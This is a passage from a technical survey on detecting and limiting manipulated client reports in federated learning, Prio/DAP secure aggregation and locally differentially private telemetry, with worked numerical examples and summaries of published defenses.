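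Mai and colleagues tested RFLPA on very uneven data, in which most clients had examples of only one class, and it withstood the attacks. In another test, they changed each client's mix of classes every 20 epochs (passes through the data). With 30 per cent of clients sending random noise, RFLPA's accuracy on MNIST was 90 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for plain averaging. These results are less reassuring for small minorities, because each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST. Even a sample of 200 should include around 20 of each digit, and average accuracy over all digits wouldn't show whether accuracy had fallen for a rare group.

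CrowdGuard and the encrypted classifier are both designed to account for honest variation between clients. CrowdGuard tests each model on other clients' data, and Bendoukha and colleagues train their classifier on honest updates from many different data distributions. Both approaches need examples that cover the kinds of data honest clients hold. General hospitals with no scans of children can't tell whether a children's hospital has improved the model on those scans, and a classifier trained without updates from children's hospitals may mistake them for an attack.

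## Prio: checking browser and phone statistics without seeing them

EIFFeL borrowed its proofs from telemetry, where limits are much easier to choose than in federated learning. A norm bound must be loose enough to accept honest clients with unusual data, and nobody knows exactly how loose that is. But when a company asks whether a phone has a certain app installed, the only valid answers are 0 and 1. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) showed how a small group of servers can enforce such limits on reports that none of them can read.

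In the two-server version, each client splits its answer into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the count. The servers could read every answer by pooling their shares, so independent organisations should run them.

### One answer, two servers

In the following example, all arithmetic wraps around at 97. An honest client wants to report a 1 and a cheating client a 40:

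| Client's value | Share for server A | Share for server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 35 | 63 | 98, which becomes 1 |
| 40 (cheating) | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Server A receives 35 from both clients. Server B receives 63 from the honest client and 5 from the cheating one, but a 5 is not suspicious, because an honest client could have split its 1 into 93 and 5. Without a further check, the servers would count the cheating client as 40 phones. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of an app developer who inflates an app's apparent popularity to get it onto the app store's home page. A developer could also send 96, which equals −1 on this clock, to make a rival's app look less popular.

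The servers therefore check that x(x − 1) = 0. Only 0 and 1 satisfy it, because 97 is prime, and on a clock of prime size a product is zero only if one of its factors is. On the clock of 100 used earlier for the masks, 25 would also pass, since 25 × 24 = 600, which becomes 0.

To get shares of x − 1, server A simply subtracts 1 from its share of x. Multiplying x by x − 1 is harder, because each server holds only part of each factor. Prio uses a method that the cryptographer Donald Beaver devised. The client picks two random numbers, a and b, calculates their product c, and splits all three between the servers. With a = 20 and b = 50, the product is 1,000, which becomes 30:

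| | Server A | Server B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 35 | 63 | 1 |
| x − 1 | 34 | 63 | 0 |
| a | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| b | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| c | 77 | 50 | 30 |

The servers now tell each other their shares of two differences, d = x − a and e = (x − 1) − b. Here d is 78 and e is 47. These numbers reveal nothing about x, because neither server knows a or b. The product the servers want is

x(x − 1) = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c

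Both servers have d and e, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own, with server A also adding de. Server A gets 42 and server B gets 55. These sum to 97, which is 0 modulo 97, so the report passes without revealing to either server whether the client answered 0 or 1. For the cheating client's 40, with the same a, b and c, the servers get 7 and 1. These sum to 8, so the servers reject the report.

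A client can cheat in this version because it supplies c. If it reports 40, it can work out in advance that the result would be 8 and make c too small by 8. The servers would then get 0 and accept the report.

Prio closes the hole with the random test described for EIFFeL. Because the servers also multiply any discrepancy by the test's random position r, the client can't choose an error in c that reliably cancels it. If the condition involves M multiplications, the chance that an invalid report passes is at most

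(2M + 1) / (number of positions on the clock)

With one multiplication and a clock with 97 positions, the chance is 3/97, or about 3 per cent. A real system can use a clock with about 2¹²⁸ positions, which makes the chance less than one in 10³⁵ for a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions.

If every server follows the protocol, Prio always accepts reports from honest clients with working software and almost never accepts invalid ones. The statistical tests in the earlier cases are more prone to false alarms and missed detections. A dishonest server can make a valid report fail or falsify its own total, but it can't read anyone's answer as long as at least one other server is honest.

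### Speeds, categories and medians

To report a number in a range, a client sends the number and its binary digits. For a speed between 0 and 255 km/h, it sends nine hidden numbers: the speed and its eight digits. The servers check that each digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together make up the speed. To report one of several categories, the client sends a list with a 1 for its category and 0 for the others, and the servers check that the list contains exactly one 1. To contribute to a variance, the client sends its value x and x², and the servers check that the second number is the square of the first.

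Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that no compact encoding of this kind can give the exact median of numbers from a large range. But for a small range, the counts per category are enough to compute it, and a median limits the effect of false reports. If 9,900 honest cars report an average speed of 60 km/h and 100 manipulated ones report 200 km/h, the mean rises by 1.4 km/h, while the median hardly changes.

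Prio takes little computation. For the survey with 434 questions, a client needed 26 milliseconds, and the servers processed each submission in under 2 milliseconds on average. In a test that added up lists of numbers on five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while a system with conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per report, however complicated the condition is, but the client's upload grows with the number of multiplications in the condition.

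### From upload to total

Two documents standardize this idea. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (VDAF; Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, including Prio3, a faster successor to Prio. A revision in January 2026 halved how many numbers Prio3 needs for a range check, so checking a speed of up to 200 km/h now takes eight numbers instead of 16. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the messages that the participants exchange. DAP always uses two servers, the Leader and the Helper, and a separate party called the collector receives the result.

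The client splits its measurement into two shares and encrypts one for each server. It adds the time and a random report ID, then sends everything to the Leader, which can't read the Helper's share. The Leader discards reports it has already counted and forwards the Helper's shares to the Helper. The two servers then run the check. Part of the check's randomness comes from a key that the servers must keep secret from clients, because a client that knew it could forge a proof for an invalid value.

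If a report fails the check, the servers leave it out of the total and the Leader may not resubmit it. Retries are allowed only if the report's timestamp was too far in the future or the Helper didn't recognise the key. DAP has separate error codes for failed proofs, repeated reports, failed decryption and reports that arrive after their batch has closed. An overall rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of manipulation, since it also includes network retries and wrong clocks, and even a failed proof may come from a software bug.

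Valid reports go into a running total for their batch, such as all reports from one hour. If the collector requests the result, the Leader must withhold it until the batch contains a minimum number of valid reports. Geoghegan and colleagues don't specify that number, because it depends on what the clients are measuring. The Leader and the Helper also compare their report counts and a checksum of the report IDs to make sure they have counted the same reports. Each server then encrypts its share of the total for the collector, which adds the two shares.

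After that, the servers close the batch. Suppose they released a total of 412 yes answers from 1,000 clients, then added one more report and released a total of 413. Anyone who compared the two totals would know that the late client answered yes.

### Where the standards stand, and who uses them

Neither document is final. VDAF belongs to the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The document history of the IETF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026) lists version 22, dated 14 August 2026, as the newest. The IRTF's steering group has been voting on it since 18 October, with no objections in the three votes recorded by 29 October. It is due to appear as an informational document.

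DAP is meant to become a standard. Version 20 is dated 21 October 2026. The IETF working group has reached consensus on it, but its status page still lists a revised draft as needed to address issues from the group's final review. DAP is also held up by a document it refers to, probably VDAF.

Mozilla started testing Prio in Firefox in 2018. During the pandemic, Apple and Google used it in their exposure notification system, which warned people who had been near someone infected. Health authorities wanted to know how often phones gave these warnings without learning whose phones were involved. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the two servers, and the phones also added random noise to their answers. The non-profit later offered other organisations a similar service called Divvi Up, and in 2023 Mozilla chose it for Firefox telemetry.

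Published code for the current protocol includes a Rust library from Divvi Up and an implementation by Cloudflare, both listed in the IETF's document history. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API*, by Thomson of Mozilla (2026), adapts the protocol for measuring how well online advertisements work. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP*, by Wang of Apple and Patton of Cloudflare (2026), describes how to send the settings for a new measurement along with the protocol's ordinary web requests. These draft extensions show which companies are interested in DAP, but not how many devices use it.

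### Lies that pass the check

A client with no app installed can still answer 1, and the proof will be valid because 1 is a permitted answer. Geoghegan and colleagues distinguish validity from correctness, and DAP checks only validity. If people report their height and the permitted range is 80 to 250 cm, DAP rejects a report of 400 cm but accepts a report of 250 cm from a short person.

The check does limit how far false reports can move the result. If m clients lie about a yes-or-no question, the count changes by at most m. This limit is looser if clients randomise their own answers, because each false report then carries more weight. For an average over n clients, m liars can move the result by at most m/n times the width of the permitted range. The heights above span 170 cm, so ten liars among 1,000 people can shift the average by up to 1.7 cm.

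Rare answers are easier to distort. Suppose one million phones report and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, have a certain app. If 5,000 other phones falsely report having it, 0.5 per cent of the reports are false, but the app looks 50 per cent more popular than it is. The increase is easy to see, because the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 100. But the collector can't tell whether 5,000 reports were false or 5,000 more people installed the app.

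An attacker therefore needs many clients, but unless the servers authenticate clients, a computer can fake one by sending a few messages. At 26 milliseconds per report, one processor could prepare more than three million valid answers to the 434-question survey in a day. The economic argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues relies on the estimated cost of buying or hijacking phones, so it doesn't apply if the attacker needs no phones. DAP rejects exact copies of a report, but the attacker can give each fake report its own ID.

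Fake clients also threaten privacy. If the minimum batch size is 1,000, an attacker who sees the total can submit 999 fake reports, wait for one honest client, and subtract the fake answers from the total to get the honest client's answer. The Leader is in the best position to do this because it receives all the reports and, in one of DAP's two modes, can choose almost freely which ones go into a batch.

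### Authenticating clients without identifying their answers

As their main countermeasure, Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating clients and limiting how many reports each can send. A client could prove its identity through a user account or an identity that the manufacturer programs into the device. An attacker who controls 100 authenticated phones, each allowed one report a day, can add at most 100 false answers a day instead of millions.

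The Helper must also be able to check the authentication, or a dishonest Leader could invent clients. Clients communicate only with the Leader, so DAP lets them attach extra data to a report, such as a Privacy Pass token. One server issues these tokens to clients it has checked, and another can confirm that a token is genuine without learning which client received it. The rate limit has to apply when clients collect their tokens, because afterwards nobody can tell which tokens belong to the same client.

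Authentication can make reports less anonymous. Even if the servers can't read a report, they may learn who sent it and when, which is sensitive if only people with a certain illness use the app. To prevent this, clients can send reports through a proxy that checks their identity and removes details such as the IP address. The clients then have to trust the proxy not to share what it knows with the servers, and the servers have to trust it to keep out fake clients.

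DAP doesn't require authentication because many apps have no user accounts, so their makers have no obvious way to authenticate anyone. It also mentions adding noise to the totals, which protects privacy but doesn't stop false answers from skewing the result.

Device attestation, in which hardware proves which program is running, would make it harder to send reports from modified software. Barnes and colleagues suggest that if clients run inside protected hardware, an operator may be able to assume that none of them is malicious and skip the validity check. The servers would then not have to communicate about every report, but the assumption seems optimistic for anything a sensor measures. An attacker who warms a temperature sensor gets a false reading from unmodified software on a genuine device. Skipping the check also removes the limit on the damage an attacker can do after breaking into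 the hardware.

### Grouped statistics with Mastic

A total for a whole population can hide a problem in one part of it, so a browser maker might want to count crashes in each country without asking users to reveal where they are. With Prio, each client could send a list with one entry per country, but the list becomes very long if the maker also wants to distinguish software versions. With 200 countries and 50 versions, every report would have 10,000 entries.

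Barnes and colleagues point to a technique that can group measurements by private attributes, and Mastic is a protocol built for this purpose. Each client gives the two servers short keys that they can expand into shares for any group. For a client in France whose browser crashed, the servers might get these shares:

| Group | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 35 | 63 | 98, which becomes 1 |
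| Germany | 20 | 77 | 97, which becomes 0 |
| Spain | 51 | 46 | 97, which becomes 0 |

Neither server can tell from its own column which country the client is in. The servers add up each row over all clients to get the number of crashes per country. They also check that each client counts in only one group and that its measurement is within the limits.

Grouping clients can make manipulation easier to notice. Suppose one million browsers report and 1 per cent have crashed. An attacker who adds 50 false crash reports raises the overall count from 10,000 to 10,050, well within its normal variation. But if all 50 go to a group with 500 honest clients and five real crashes, that group's crash rate jumps from 1 to 10 per cent. They also do more harm there, for instance if the maker withdraws a software version because of them. Since the grouping attribute is as hidden as the measurement, an attacker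 can claim to belong to any group.

An operator who notices such a jump can't easily investigate it. DAP allows the servers to aggregate each report only once, so they can't aggregate reports by country first and then split the reports from the country with the jump by software version. They have to choose the finer groups in advance or wait for new reports.

### Norm bounds with PINE

Prio can also add up model updates, but its range check takes a lot of work for them. With 16-bit entries, the original encoding turns every entry into 17 hidden numbers, so a client would have to share about 28 million numbers for McMahan and colleagues' digit model. A norm bound seems to take less work because the servers only have to check that the sum of the squared entries is below a limit, but that sum wraps around if it gets too large.

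Suppose an update's length may be at most 5, so its squared length may be at most 25. An honest client sends (3, 4), whose squared length is 25. A cheating client sends (22, 1), whose squared length is 485. If the check uses only the remainder after dividing by 97, 485 becomes 0 and the update passes. A larger divisor makes such updates harder to find by accident, but an attacker can still calculate them.

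The same problem came up in ACORN, where clients give an approximate proof that no number is large enough to wrap around. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement* (PINE), listed in the IETF's *References to draft-irtf-cfrg-vdaf* as a draft that builds on VDAF, applies a similar idea in Prio's setting. After the client has fixed its update, the protocol chooses random signs for the entries, and the client proves that the resulting sum is small. For (3, 4), the sum is always between −7 and 7. For (22, 1), it is ±21 or ±23, so every choice of signs exposes the cheating client. In a long update, large entries can cancel by chance, so PINE repeats the test with different signs. The client no longer needs to split every entry into binary digits, which removes most of the extra traffic.

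PINE needs two independent servers, while ACORN needs only one. But if a proof fails in PINE, the servers exclude only that report, whereas a failed proof in the faster version of ACORN forces the server to abandon the whole round.

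## Randomised telemetry: how far fake reports reach and how they are caught

Prio hides each answer by splitting it between two servers, so the collector has to find a second organisation to run one of them. An older approach needs only one server. Each client randomises its answer before sending it, and the server corrects for the randomness when it adds up the reports. The server can read every report, unlike a server under secure aggregation, but each report is mostly noise and reveals little about the client or whether the client lied.

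### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) describes a version for yes-or-no questions. The client sends its true answer with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the opposite answer with probability (1 − ε)/2. If ε is 0.1, these probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent.

Suppose that 10,000 phones report whether they have a certain app, and 1,000 of them do. On average, 550 of those 1,000 send a yes, and so do 4,050 of the 9,000 phones without the app. The server receives about 4,600 yeses. The average would be 4,500 if no phone had the app and 5,500 if every phone did. Since 4,600 is a tenth of the way from 4,500 to 5,500, the server estimates that 10 per cent of phones have the app, but it can't tell which ones.

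The general guarantee is local differential privacy, which requires any report to be at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under any other. In the example, a phone with the app is 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely to report yes as a phone without it. The privacy parameter under the strict definition is therefore ln(1.22), or about 0.2, which is twice the ε in the formula above.

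Google's RAPPOR (described in 2014) and a system in Apple's iOS (described in 2017) both collect data under local differential privacy. A central task for both is to find the most common values in a very large set of possible values. Local differential privacy appeals to companies because they never hold the raw data, and users don't have to trust anything beyond their own device.

### Why a false report counts ten times

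In the example, an app that everybody has gets only 1,000 more yeses than an app that nobody has. The server has to scale that difference up to the full range from 0 to 100 per cent, so every report counts ten times, or 1/ε. For honest clients, the scaling only undoes the randomisation. If a client skips the randomisation and always sends a yes, its report still counts ten times, although there is no randomisation to undo.

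Cheu and colleagues write yes as +1 and no as −1 and estimate the mean. If m of n messages change from −1 to +1, the estimate rises by 2m/(εn). The table applies this to 100 of the 10,000 clients, with ε still at 0.1:

| Cause | Change in the mean | Change in the share of yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clients change their true answer from no to yes, then randomise as prescribed | 0.02 | 1 point |
| 100 messages change from no to yes | 0.2 | 10 points |
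| Chance variation among honest clients (one standard deviation) | 0.1 | 5 points |

An attacker who takes over 100 phones at random gains a little over half of the 10 points, because about 45 of those phones would have sent a yes anyway. That is still more than five times the gain from ordinary lying.

In a larger population, the attacker needs a smaller share of the clients. With a million clients, the mean's standard deviation falls to 0.01, and 1,000 changed messages move the mean by 0.02. Controlling 0.1 per cent of the clients is therefore enough to shift the result by two standard deviations, which took 1 per cent in the smaller population. More privacy (a smaller ε) increases the noise and the attacker's influence equally.

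### More categories give the attacker more room

Many surveys ask for one of d categories, such as the word a user typed. Cheu and colleagues measure the total error by adding up the differences between the estimated and true shares of all categories. Clients that lie about their category but randomise properly can cause a total error of about m/n. Clients that choose their messages freely can cause about

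(m/n) × √d / ε

if we ignore constants and a logarithmic factor. For 100 categories and ε = 1, that is ten times as much. The estimate becomes worthless once the attacker controls a share of roughly ε/√d of the clients, which is 10 per cent for 100 categories and 1 per cent for 10,000.

The square root comes from how little a report reveals about groups of categories. Cheu and colleagues prove that if the 100 categories are split at random into two halves, a report with privacy parameter ε typically reveals which half a client belongs to with a parameter of only about ε/√d, or 0.1 in the example. To tell whether the population leans towards one half, the server has to scale up this weak evidence by a factor of √d/ε, which scales up false reports along with honest ones.

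An attacker's extra influence grows with size for some statistics, but for averages of norm-bounded model updates, the best protocols limit it to about 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, however many parameters the model has.

The harm fake clients can do also depends on the protocol. In the ExplicitHist protocol, the server assigns each client a random list with a +1 or −1 for every category. The client looks up the sign for its own category, randomises it and sends it. Over many clients, the signs for all other categories cancel out. A fake client controls only one sign, so a report that helps its target also helps about half of the other categories. If clients draw the lists themselves, honest reports are exactly as accurate as before, so a company that tests only with honest clients would see no difference. But a fake client can then send any list it likes, and the largest possible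 total error grows from about m√d/(εn) to md/(εn), another factor of ten for 100 categories.

### Manipulation that looks like an honest population

Cheu and colleagues also prove that in any locally differentially private protocol where each client sends a single message, some manipulations are practically indistinguishable from honest data.

In an attack on yes-or-no answers, the attacker picks each client with probability m/(2n) and makes it send a yes without randomising. If n = 10,000, m = 100, ε = 0.1 and half of the honest clients would truthfully answer yes, this affects about 50 clients and raises the chance that any given message is a yes from 50 to 50.25 per cent. An honest population in which about 55 per cent of clients would truthfully answer yes would produce the same rate. The messages are independent in both cases, so the server cannot use them to tell the two apart.

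The two situations differ only in that the attacker has to stop after m clients, while random selection occasionally picks more. In the version that Cheu, Smith and Ullman published in 2021, the statistical distance between them is at most 0.1. A test can therefore detect the attack at most ten percentage points more often than it raises a false alarm about the honest population. If its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, it misses the attack at least 85 per cent of the time.

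In this example, the shift of 2.5 points is smaller than the chance variation of 5 points. With a million clients and the same share of attackers, the shift stays at 2.5 points while the chance variation drops to 0.5 points. The server's estimate is then precise but wrong, and the server cannot detect the error from the reports.

Since testing can't solve this, Cheu and colleagues recommend preventing clients from choosing which message they send. Cryptographic protocols can force a client to randomise correctly, though they require some extra communication, and specially made scratch cards can do the same for paper surveys. The attacker can then lie only about the true answer. Alternatively, the collector can omit local noise and check hidden answers cryptographically, as Prio does.

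### What a forged report looks like

The theorem concerns the best possible attack. The attacks researchers have built tend to be more aggressive, which leaves traces. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two tests for these traces.

A good protocol to see the traces in is optimal unary encoding. Each client writes a list with a 1 for its own category and a 0 for every other one. It then keeps the 1 with probability 1/2 and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1, q is about 0.27. The server estimates the share of each category as

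(share of reports with a 1 there − q) / (1/2 − q)

With 100 categories, an honest report contains about 27 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Almost all of them are noise.

The following example uses these settings but is not from the paper. Of 10,000 clients, 9,500 are honest, with 60 per cent in category A and 40 per cent in category B. The other 500 are fake clients meant to promote ten categories nobody uses. In the maximal gain attack, which dates from 2021, each fake report has a 1 for all ten targets. Dividing by 1/2 − q gives each fake report the weight of 3.2 clients for every target, so each of the ten unused categories appears to have about 1,580 clients. If the fake clients had only reported a false category, they could have added 500 clients in total across the ten.

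A report with only ten ones would look odd, so the attacker adds 17 more at random to reach the average of 27. Each fake report then looks ordinary by itself, and the server can detect the manipulation only by counting across the whole collection. Honest reports contain exactly 27 ones only about 9 per cent of the time, so the server expects about 900 such reports. It gets about 1,350, an excess of 16 standard deviations.

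### Finding the fake clients

The first test, which Li and colleagues call Diffstats, tries to identify the clients behind such an excess:

1. For every possible number of ones, the server counts the reports that contain it and compares the count with what honest clients would produce.
2. It sets aside the reports whose number of ones fits the expectation best. The rest are suspects.
3. Among the suspects, it finds the six categories with the most ones and goes through every combination of those six. Each combination picks out the suspects that have a 1 for all the categories in it.
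4. It removes those clients and measures how well the remaining reports fit the expected counts, using the chi-square statistic Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.
5. It sets aside the next best-fitting number of ones and repeats the search with fewer suspects. At the end, it flags the group whose removal left the best fit.

The third step protects honest clients from being flagged. In the example, about 850 honest reports also contain exactly 27 ones. The chance that an honest report has a 1 for six particular unused categories is about 0.27⁶, or one in 2,600, so hardly any of the 850 are flagged.

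Li and colleagues compared Diffstats with an earlier method, frequent-itemset detection, which looks for sets of categories that suspiciously many reports support together. They used three datasets: a synthetic one with a million clients and 1,024 categories, one covering the use of 1,496 emoji by 218,477 clients, and one of 723,090 fire department records with 296 categories. By default, 5 per cent of clients were fake and promoted ten categories, and ε was 1. Diffstats reached an F1 score of about 0.8 in most cases, and the earlier method about 0.3.

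An F1 score doesn't show how many of the errors are missed attackers and how many are honest clients wrongly flagged. If Diffstats caught all 50,000 fake clients among a million, a score of 0.8 would mean that it also flagged 25,000 honest ones. If the earlier method also caught every fake client, a score of 0.3 would mean that it flagged over 230,000 honest ones.

Frequent-itemset detection also fails if there are only one or two targets, or if each fake report supports a different random selection of targets. Diffstats still worked in both cases. It was weaker on the fire department records, because genuine reports are more likely to have exactly the average number of ones when there are fewer categories, which makes an excess of such reports less noticeable. Diffstats took under two and a half minutes in the slowest case, whereas the earlier method often ran for more than an hour.

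Li and colleagues then designed the adaptive pattern attack to beat their own test. The attacker varies the number of ones from report to report so that the fake reports follow the honest distribution. This removed the excess at 27 and reduced the F1 score of both methods to zero on all three datasets. The attacker loses very little by disguising the reports this way. The colluding clients in *Your Privacy My Cloak* similarly made their updates resemble honest noisy ones.

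### Checking whether the population is possible

The second test checks whether the estimates could describe a real population, without identifying clients. Each client belongs to one category, so the estimated category counts should add up to about n.

Adding up all the estimates doesn't work. In the example, the ten targets appear to have 15,800 clients, but the fake reports contain fewer ones than expected in the other 90 categories. The 88 categories that are neither targets nor in use come out at about −170 clients each, and the overall total is a harmless 9,700. Li and colleagues therefore leave out all categories that could be empty. The estimate for an empty category varies around zero with a standard deviation of

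√(nq(1 − q)) / (1/2 − q)

which is about 190 clients in the example. The server multiplies this by a factor that depends on how certain it wants to be of excluding empty categories, and it keeps only the estimates above the resulting threshold. It chooses the lowest threshold at which empty categories that slip through should add less than 2 per cent of n. Here, that is roughly 550 clients. Categories A and B and the ten targets exceed it, and their estimates add up to about 25,000, although only 10,000 clients reported. The server raises an alarm.

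Against the adaptive pattern attack, this test classified almost every dataset correctly when at least 5 per cent of clients were fake. Each setting had only 20 attacked and 20 clean datasets, however, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. With 1 per cent of clients fake, accuracy dropped sharply:

| Dataset | Optimal unary encoding | Local hashing | ExplicitHist |
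|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Emoji | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fire department | 50% | 65% | 53% |

In local hashing, each client uses a random function to sort the categories into a few bins and reports a randomised bin. The fake clients could choose their own randomness in both this protocol and ExplicitHist. Half of the datasets were clean, so a test that never raised an alarm would also score 50 per cent.

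Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the attack's weakness, but a weak attack can still do considerable harm. In the example with 100 categories, if 1 per cent of clients were fake, they could add 3.2 percentage points to each of ten unused categories, which would then seem to account for almost a third of the population. If the honest clients are spread over many small categories that fall below the threshold, the remaining estimates can still add up to less than n.

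The test does best on generalised randomised response, the most fragile protocol. Each client sends one category, either its own or a random other one. With 1,024 categories and ε = 0.5, it sends its own with a probability of 0.16 per cent and any particular other category with a probability of 0.10 per cent. The server divides by the small difference between these probabilities to estimate how many clients are in each category, so one report counts as about 1,580 clients. The test caught attacks on this protocol even when only 1 per cent of clients were fake, because the estimates then add up to many times the population. Its accuracy was lowest when ε was 0.1, which adds more noise, falling to 88 to 95 per cent on two of the datasets.

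Even at the 0.01 per cent that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible, an attacker would control 100 phones in a million. With generalised randomised response, those 100 phones could make an unused category look like 16 per cent of the population, compared with only 0.05 per cent under optimal unary encoding with the same ε. Generalised randomised response is also far noisier when everyone is honest, so an operator has little reason to use it for so many categories.

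### Measurements on a scale

Numbers such as ages, incomes or ratings have an order, so an attacker can try to push the whole distribution upwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes*, compared how well different protocols withstand this. Some protocols divide the scale into bins and treat the bins as categories. Another, called Square Wave, has each client report a number that is more likely to be near its true value than far from it. The server then estimates the smooth distribution that best fits the reports.

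Square Wave was among the most robust, because its smoothing spreads a cluster of fake reports over neighbouring values. ExplicitHist and local hashing were also robust if the server assigned the randomness, as the theory of Cheu and colleagues would suggest. From about ε = 1 upwards, fake reports were hardly more effective than choosing a false value and randomising it properly.

The accompanying test compares the actual reports with simulated honest ones. The server estimates the distribution of client values from the reports it received, simulates clients whose values follow that distribution, and randomises those values as the protocol prescribes. The simulated and actual reports should look alike if all clients were honest. Reports that clients made up instead of generating through the protocol lack the expected kind of randomness.

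With 5 per cent of clients fake, the test achieved an AUC above 0.92 on Square Wave, optimal unary encoding and the protocols in which clients choose their own randomness. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked dataset looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would have to accept. Attacks that escaped the test had little more effect than ordinary lying.

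Some of these attacks are easy to recognise, though. A fake client using optimal unary encoding pushes a distribution over 32 bins upwards by sending a list whose only 1 is in the highest bin. At ε = 1, an honest report has about nine ones, and only one in 2,700 has exactly one 1, in any bin. An attacker who added some noise would be harder to find.

### Why the tests don't contradict the theorem

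Cheu and colleagues prove that no test can catch every attack, yet the tests in the experiments caught nearly all the attacks tried. These results are compatible because the tests detect mistakes that an attacker can avoid. Diffstats works only if the fake reports have the wrong distribution of ones. The second test works only if the estimates describe an impossible population, as they will when an attacker tries to raise ten categories by 16 points each.

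A more modest attack can stay within both limits. In the example with 500 fake clients, suppose that every fake report has a 1 for one target and a 0 for categories A and B. The attacker fills in the other categories so that the number of ones varies as it does in honest reports. The server then estimates 51 per cent for A, 32 per cent for B and 16 per cent for the target. These add up to 99 per cent, so neither test detects the attack, even though 5 per cent of the clients have made a nonexistent group appear to be 16 per cent of the total. A server that also checked how often ones occur together could still notice that the target's ones coincide with zeros for A and B too often. The attack in the theorem avoids this pattern too, but can only produce a smaller shift.

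Outside knowledge can help detect manipulation that the reports alone don't reveal. If a trustworthy survey last month found no clients in the target category, a jump to 16 per cent deserves an investigation, although, as with a sum, the change could be genuine.

None of these tests can detect lies told before the randomisation, because a fake client that claims to belong to category B and then follows the protocol sends exactly what an honest member of B would send. *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* concludes that the server can't detect such lies without prior knowledge of the true distribution or some way to authenticate clients. These lies do less damage than forged reports, so a test that catches forgeries still pushes attackers towards less effective manipulation.

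### Repairing a corrupted estimate

The server can delete the fake clients' reports if it can identify those clients, but an alarm from the second test doesn't show which reports to delete. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest either collecting the data again or correcting the estimates. Honest clients lose some privacy in a second collection because each new randomised report reveals a little more about them. The fake clients may also take part again.

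The simplest correction uses the fact that shares can't be negative and must add up to 100 per cent. A method called Norm-Sub sets negative estimates to zero and shifts all the others by the same amount until the total is right. In the example with ten targets, it has to subtract 12.5 points from each of the 12 positive estimates:

| Category | Honest clients | Estimate under attack | After Norm-Sub |
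|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55.3% | 42.8% |
| B | 40% | 36.3% | 23.8% |
| Each of the ten targets | 0% | 15.8% | 3.3% |

The correction removes most of the attacker's gain, but it subtracts as much from A and B as from the targets because it can't distinguish them. The ten unused categories still account for a third of the population.

Engineers use Norm-Sub to reduce ordinary noise, whether or not they expect an attack. Li and colleagues found that it recovered corrupted data about as well as LDPRecover, which was designed for attacks and subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution. Both methods force the shares to be non-negative and add up to 100 per cent, and Li and colleagues suspect that this condition accounts for most of the recovery.

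A third method subtracts the smallest estimate from all the others and rescales the result. It often reduced the attacker's gain the most, but its overall error was usually no better, because it also shrinks the estimates for categories that really are common. Li and colleagues recommend it only where large errors are likely anyway, as in generalised randomised response with many categories and a small ε.

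Their own method corrects only the low estimates, which noise could have pushed below zero, and then rescales all the estimates to sum to 100 per cent. This preserves the ratios between common categories. At a similar overall error, it kept more of the truly common categories than Norm-Sub or LDPRecover, which matters to a company that wants to know the most popular emoji. But it also preserves the ranking of a target that the attacker has already made common.

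## Vehicle and computer fleets: manipulated data in training pipelines

A company that manages office computers or builds cars knows which devices exist, what their hardware can do and what they reported last month, whereas a collector that surveys anonymous phones has little besides the reports to judge them by. The company can use this knowledge to look for manipulated data in its statistics and in the models it trains.

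### Poisoned counts from office computers

Security software can detect intruders by flagging when one program starts another that it rarely starts. In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), who all worked at the security company F-Secure, studied how attackers could poison a model that does this, called Process Launch Distribution.

Each computer counts how often each program starts each other program and sends the counts to the server as its local model. The server adds up the counts from all computers and scores every pair of programs:

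score(A, B) = (share of launches in which A starts B) / (share in which A starts anything × share in which anything starts B)

Suppose that in a million launches, A starts other programs 20,000 times and other programs start B 5,000 times. If A and B were unrelated, A would start B about 100 times. If it does so only twice, the score is 0.02. (The actual formula also includes small constants that keep rare programs from producing extreme scores.)

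The server then sorts launches into ten categories by score. Category 1 covers the 90 per cent of launches with the highest scores, and only about one launch in 100,000 is in category 6 or above. Before the break-in, an intruder who plans to use an unusual launch wants the model to treat it as common.

One way to do this is to report a huge count for that launch. In one experiment, the target was Microsoft Teams starting Outlook, which five of 3,149 computers had reported once each. A single malicious computer moved the target from category 6 to category 1 by reporting about 13,900 such launches. An attacker can also report many other rare launches, so that the target no longer ranks among the rarest. This usually moved the target from category 6 to category 4. An attacker could also report negative counts to make a program look less active, but the server can refuse them, and Prio could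 enforce the same rule on hidden counts.

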